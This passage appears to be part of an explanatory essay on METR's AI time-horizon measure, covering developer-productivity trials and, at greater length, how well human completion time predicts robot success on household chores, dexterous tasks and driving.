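The two findings are easier to reconcile if we remember that the developers' hours are those of insiders. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of about an hour, and on its success curve a 90-minute task has a 40% chance of success. If a task that takes an insider 90 minutes would take a contractor between 8 and 24 hours, the chance drops to about 4–11%. Trying an assistant that fails so often, then checking and repairing its work, can easily take longer than doing the task by hand.

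### The second trial

METR began another experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) published the results in February. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* quotes them together with the earlier estimate:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
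| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Newly recruited developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates moved from a slowdown toward a speed-up, though both later intervals are consistent with no effect. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon more than five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Taking the figures for the original and returning developers at face value, the ratio of time needed with AI to time needed without it fell by about 31%. The horizon correctly predicted the direction of this change but could not have been used to calculate its size.

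The later estimates are probably too pessimistic. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some participants withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

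Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI saves 60% of the time on 40 of them and none on the rest, for a true saving of 24%. If the developer leaves 30 of those 40 tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is about 9%.

Becker and colleagues also consider the recorded times unreliable for developers who run several agents at once. If someone supervises four tasks over the same four hours, each appears to take four hours, although it needed only about one hour of attention. METR still thinks that AI from late 2025 probably sped developers up, but it no longer trusts this experimental design to measure by how much. Some developers reported very large gains, but METR's first trial had shown that such self-reports can be quite unreliable.

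### Comparing two assistants

METR's November 2026 pilot avoids several of these problems. It found that people with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had an AI assistant, so nobody had to agree to work without one. METR gave every participant the same task, so they couldn't withhold any. It also counted only the hours people spent actively working, so time an agent spent running alone didn't distort the result.

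The resulting speed-up of 1.8 is relative to using Opus 4.6, not to working alone. Compared with working alone, Fable 5 would make people about 3.6 times as fast on this task if Opus 4.6 made them twice as fast, and 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 made no difference.

People and their agents get a precise score after every attempt to speed up a script, so the difference between assistants could be much smaller in work with slower feedback. To find out whether time horizons predict time saved, METR would need to repeat the experiment with several models and different tasks, then compare the time saved with each model's horizon.

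Even a reliable relation on single tasks wouldn't carry over directly to a whole job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That gain is large but possibly far short of eightfold, partly because people write more low-value code when writing it takes less effort.

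OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottleneck. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and an AI does all of it instantly, the researcher works at most 1.67 times as fast. A longer coding horizon can't raise that limit unless the AI also takes over some of the other 60%.

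## Physical tasks and robots

Most people can pick a key off a table, turn it the right way and unlock a door in a few seconds. This is still very hard for robots, although computers have beaten the world's best chess players since the 1990s. Roboticists call this mismatch Moravec's paradox, after the researcher Hans Moravec. If human completion time measured difficulty for machines well, unlocking a door would be far easier for them than winning a game of chess that takes people hours.

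The usual explanation is evolutionary. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, which makes AI models for controlling robots, points out that our ancestors rarely needed calculus but had to handle objects every day. Human brains are so well adapted to this that we barely notice the effort and can't put the skill into words. Language models therefore can't learn it from the web, where nobody explains how to move your arm while scrubbing a greasy pan.

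METR tries to keep rare expertise out of its scale by timing people who already know how to do a task. Nearly everyone is an expert in physical skills, so a physical task that people finish quickly can still require a great deal of perception, touch and balance.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a list of 15 everyday challenges for robots, such as using a key or making a peanut butter sandwich. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he expected them to take years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. Its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. On almost all the tasks, the robots took four to ten times as long as a person, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

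### Two minutes of coffee-making

In METR's January 2026 note on limitations, Thomas Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The figure matches a calculation in the comments on the LessWrong post *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*. The experiment in that post used no robot; the writer photographed a London flat and followed Claude's written instructions.

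A commenter counted three mistakes from which Claude could not have recovered without human help. He or she guessed that an experienced person would take about seven minutes to make coffee with milk and sugar in an unfamiliar house. With a constant hazard rate, that gives:

50% horizon = (7 ÷ 3) × ln 2 ≈ 1.6 minutes

The 95% interval of 33 seconds to 8 minutes covers only the randomness in the number of mistakes. It leaves out uncertainty about the seven minutes, about what counts as a mistake, and about how well results from one kitchen apply to others.

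The person holding the phone also did all the manual work, so the estimate is a time horizon for seeing and planning only. A robot that had to grip the kettle itself would probably have done worse. Readers later repeated the experiment in their own homes. Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes and GPT-5.5 made at most one, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 failed badly. These were single attempts in different kitchens, so they can't rank the models, but they suggest that the two-minute figure was already out of date for some of them.

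### A hundred household chores

The BEHAVIOR Challenge provides much better data. In this yearly contest, a simulated two-armed robot on wheels has to complete household chores such as loading a car or cooking bacon. People demonstrated each of the 100 chores in the 2026 contest 200 times, taking 5.9 minutes on average. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that the winning system completed 48.2% of attempts and their own system, which came second, completed 41.2%. The 2025 winner completed 12.4% on a set of 50 chores, with a more generous time limit.

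Completing about half of all six-minute chores suggests a horizon of about six minutes, but that time comes from demonstrators working by remote control, which is usually slower than working by hand. If a person could do the same chores by hand in a third of the time, the horizon would be about two minutes. In its July 2025 study of other domains, METR similarly used the length of the demonstrations as the human time for 18 tasks from RLBench, another simulated robot benchmark.

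The growth rate is even less certain. Going from 12.4% to 48.2% adds about 1.9 to the log-odds of success. That would be about three doublings of the horizon in a year with METR's average slope of 0.6, but more than 20 with the slope of 0.08 from the written office tasks. The two contests also used different sets of chores.

The published averages allow two rough checks of whether chores that take people longer are also harder for the robot. The 50 chores carried over from 2025 took the demonstrators 397 seconds on average, which means that the 50 new ones took about 306. The system built by He and colleagues completed 38.1% of attempts on the 2025 chores and 43.8% on the new ones. In a separate comparison of two ways of executing its movements, 60 of the chores had at least one starting layout from which the system succeeded both ways. Those 60 took people 313 seconds on average, so the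 other 40 must have taken about 409.

Both checks suggest that success falls as human completion time rises. But success on individual chores ranged from 0% to 100%, so a six-point difference between two sets of 50 could easily be due to chance.

Differences between individual chores are much larger. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the previous year's winning system, cites turning on a radio as a simple task and cooking a hot dog as a complex one. Over three rounds of tests, He and colleagues' system cooked hot dogs in 87% of attempts but turned on the radio in only 67%. It put away a jar of honey every time, attached a camera to a tripod in 7% of attempts and never managed to clean a trumpet.

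### Contact, precision and novelty

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, compared the failures of their ninth-place BEHAVIOR entry on ten chores with those of their 2025 system on the same chores. Full success rose from 20% to 36%. Failures from doing steps in the wrong order fell by about half, from 13 to 6.7 (the counts are fractional because they divided an attempt with several causes of failure among those causes). Failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate picking up and placing, went from 29.8 to 32.2 and made up about half of the newer system's total. One likely reason they did not fall is that the newer robot more often got far enough to reach the difficult movements.

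Short tasks show the effect of precision more directly. *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, gives success rates for ten control systems. These are one system's results on six jobs, most of which would take a person only seconds:

| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Open a latched door | 69% |
| Open a laptop | 63% |
| Load and start a microwave | 47% |
| Hammer a nail | 5% |
| Flip a sponge | 1% |
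| Connect a charger and cable | 1% |

Loading and starting a microwave involves several steps and surely takes a person longer than flipping a sponge, yet the system succeeded at the microwave task far more often. None of the ten systems flipped the sponge in more than 1% of attempts.

Real robots show similar gaps. *Foresight* (2026), a study of how to detect robot failures, includes a robot arm that ran for about 1,150 movement steps per attempt. The arm succeeded in 50% of attempts at arranging objects but only 8% at a precise Lego task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot abilities for Epoch AI, reports that Physical Intelligence's robots successfully folded 95% of T-shirts and shorts but 75% of harder items such as jeans.

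Novelty can make a task much harder for a robot without making it noticeably longer for a person. Larchenko and colleagues' learned system scored 0.757 on the bacon-cooking chore in 2025 but zero in 2026. In seven of the ten test kitchens, the bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimeters lower than in any training demonstration. A person would have bent down to reach it. The lower shelf can't be the only cause, because the robot also scored zero in the other three kitchens.

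*LIBERO-Industry* (2026) tested five control systems on 36 simulated factory tasks they had not trained on. Each system made 360 attempts, and none completed a single task. The result doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the tasks being new and how much was due to the strict rules about how each job had to proceed.

Robots have done better in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence trained one model on data from around 104 homes. In unfamiliar homes, it performed almost as well as a model trained in the test homes, though it often failed on its first try. A later model folded 50 items it had never seen in a home that was also new to it. But Rivière and Denain regard laundry and tidying as exceptions, and found almost no evidence that robots could transfer other household skills to new places.

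### Long jobs that robots can do

A robot made by the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help and a 99.4% success rate. It worked at about 60% of human speed, so a person would have needed around 14 hours. METR does not count a bundle of small jobs as one long job, so by its rule this is a task of about a minute, done 850 times. If we treated the whole run as one activity, the roughly five failures in 14 human hours would give a 50% horizon of about two hours, which is more than 100 times as long even though the robot's ability is the same.

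Distance running also takes people a long time and involves almost no handling of objects. In April 2026 a robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds (Ars Technica, *Robot runner handily beats humans in half-marathon, setting new record*, 2026). The human record was 57 minutes 20 seconds. In the same event, one robot fell at the start line and another hit a barrier (Fortune, 2026). The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in Scientific American against inferring from one such performance that a robot has a person's general competence. The winner's time is not evidence that it could do an hour of housework.

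Rivière and Denain explain that moving around is easier for robots than handling objects because it requires less precision and no control of grip force. A robot can be ten centimeters off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

### Speed and hardware

A robot can fail because of its body, however good its AI is. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, so the robot couldn't turn the shirt the right way out. It couldn't peel an orange without a tool either. A new gripper might increase a horizon based on such tasks even if the software didn't improve.

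Heat and battery life limit how long robots can work. Operators of the Unitree G1, a common humanoid robot, get five to 15 minutes of work from it before it needs about ten minutes to cool, according to an industry analyst's podcast comments quoted by Understanding AI. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge. These limits apply to the robot's own working time, so a robot that is five times slower than a person and overheats after 15 minutes can't, without stopping to cool, finish a job that takes a person more than three minutes.

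Slowness in itself matters less, because a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner the work. The simulated robot in a study by He and colleagues was even faster than the people who operated it by remote control, taking 211 seconds compared with their 313 on chores it completed.

Giving a robot more time doesn't necessarily help it succeed. In an experiment with *MotorMind* (2026), a system that uses general vision-language models to control a robot, the success rate was 66.7% with a time limit of 300 or 450 seconds, 50% with 900 seconds, and 60% with an hour. A person who fumbles a grip usually tries again until it works, but a robot has to notice that something has gone wrong, and by then it may have knocked the object out of reach.

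### Driving

METR used a different method for driving because its data on Tesla's driver-assistance software had no separate tasks to score as pass or fail. It took the average distance between disengagements, when the software stops driving and a person takes over. It converted that distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, with equal miles of each, and multiplied the result by ln 2.

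If a self-driving car covers 100 city miles in 200 minutes and 100 highway miles in 100 minutes between disengagements, it drives for a total of five hours. Multiplying by ln 2, or 0.69, gives a horizon of about three and a half hours. METR found that self-driving horizons doubled about every 20 months, far more slowly than horizons in software or mathematics.

A three-and-a-half-hour driving horizon has little in common with a software horizon of the same length. A programmer in the third hour of a task depends on decisions made in the first, while a driver in the third hour mostly repeats what she did in the first and hardly needs to remember it. The driving horizon measures endurance in a repeated activity. A car with this horizon completes about 95% of 15-minute taxi rides, and its records may not include any ride as long as the horizon.

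The Tesla figures were also a poor measure of the best driving systems. METR thought Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead, but Waymo didn't publish the data needed for a comparison. Tesla drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work well, which would make its horizon look longer.

By September 2026 Waymo had driverless taxis in 11 cities, and Understanding AI reports that they crashed less than human drivers within the areas they served. Converting a crash rate into a horizon gives odd results. If driverless taxis averaged 20 miles an hour and had one injury crash per million miles, their 50% horizon would be about 35,000 hours, or 17 working years, but that would not mean they could carry out a 17-year project. If we also counted every time a car got stuck and needed help as a failure, the horizon of the same cars might be only a few hours.

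Comparing self-driving cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads avoids the conversion and measures what passengers and regulators care about. But it doesn't show how widely the cars can drive. Waymo's service still covers only a few urban areas, and nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

### Other measures for physical work

Failures per hour is a natural measure for repetitive jobs because it shows how often a robot needs help. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. A robot that picks 600 items an hour would need help six times an hour at 99%, but only about once every 100 minutes at 99.9%. However, the measure makes slow robots look better than they should. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed and fails once an hour fails four times for each hour of human work it replaces, so failures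 per item or per hour of human work replaced would be fairer.

The range of settings matters most in homes, where people move furniture and buy new pans. A useful test would measure how often a robot succeeds on its first attempt in homes it has never entered. The number of homes alone can mislead, because 50 similar apartments may be easier than five very different ones.

Researchers can also count the demonstrations a robot needs to learn a task. Physical Intelligence used 176 demonstrations, or about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. In August 2026, Generalist announced that its newest model could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Skild AI soon reported the same from one video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. These figures are hard to compare unless the companies also report how reliably the robot then performs and how much data it had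 already trained on. When Physical Intelligence taught its 2025 tasks to a model with no earlier robot training, the model failed at all of them.

Robots may not have a single ranking on any of these measures. *ManipScope* (2026) tested twelve control systems at its own three levels of difficulty, and all of them did worse at each harder level. The best scores were 67%, 44% and 26%, each from a different system. The systems were trained differently, so the benchmark can't show why the ranking changed.

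### Where human time still helps

Human completion time best predicts a robot's success on chores made up of many similar steps, because each extra step adds to the person's time and gives the robot another chance to fail. It no longer predicts success well when one of the steps is quick for a person but hard for a robot, such as screwing a camera onto a tripod.

Longer chores also test memory and planning, which a failures-per-hour rate would not measure. A robot has to keep track of which cupboards it has checked, and to put down what it is holding before it opens the fridge. In January 2026 Holson published a harder list of challenges that included two "long horizon" chores, taking out the trash and frying an egg. Neither takes a person more than five minutes. By September, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any challenge on the list.

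General AI systems may be able to supply the planning. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the robot on 14 chores where their learned system was weak, after GPT-6 Astra had practiced each chore in other layouts. Its average score, which gives credit for partly finished chores, was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned system. It still had trouble with pouring and precise placement, and its attempts ran about 17 times slower than real time. The simulation paused while the model computed its next action, but in a real kitchen, food in a hot pan would keep cooking.

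For chores like these, researchers could still use a human-time scale if they first checked that the robot could do each step separately, then timed people doing the whole chore by hand in the same kitchen. Lower success on longer chores would then mostly reflect the difficulty of remembering, planning and recovering from mistakes, and much less the difficulty of a single awkward grip.
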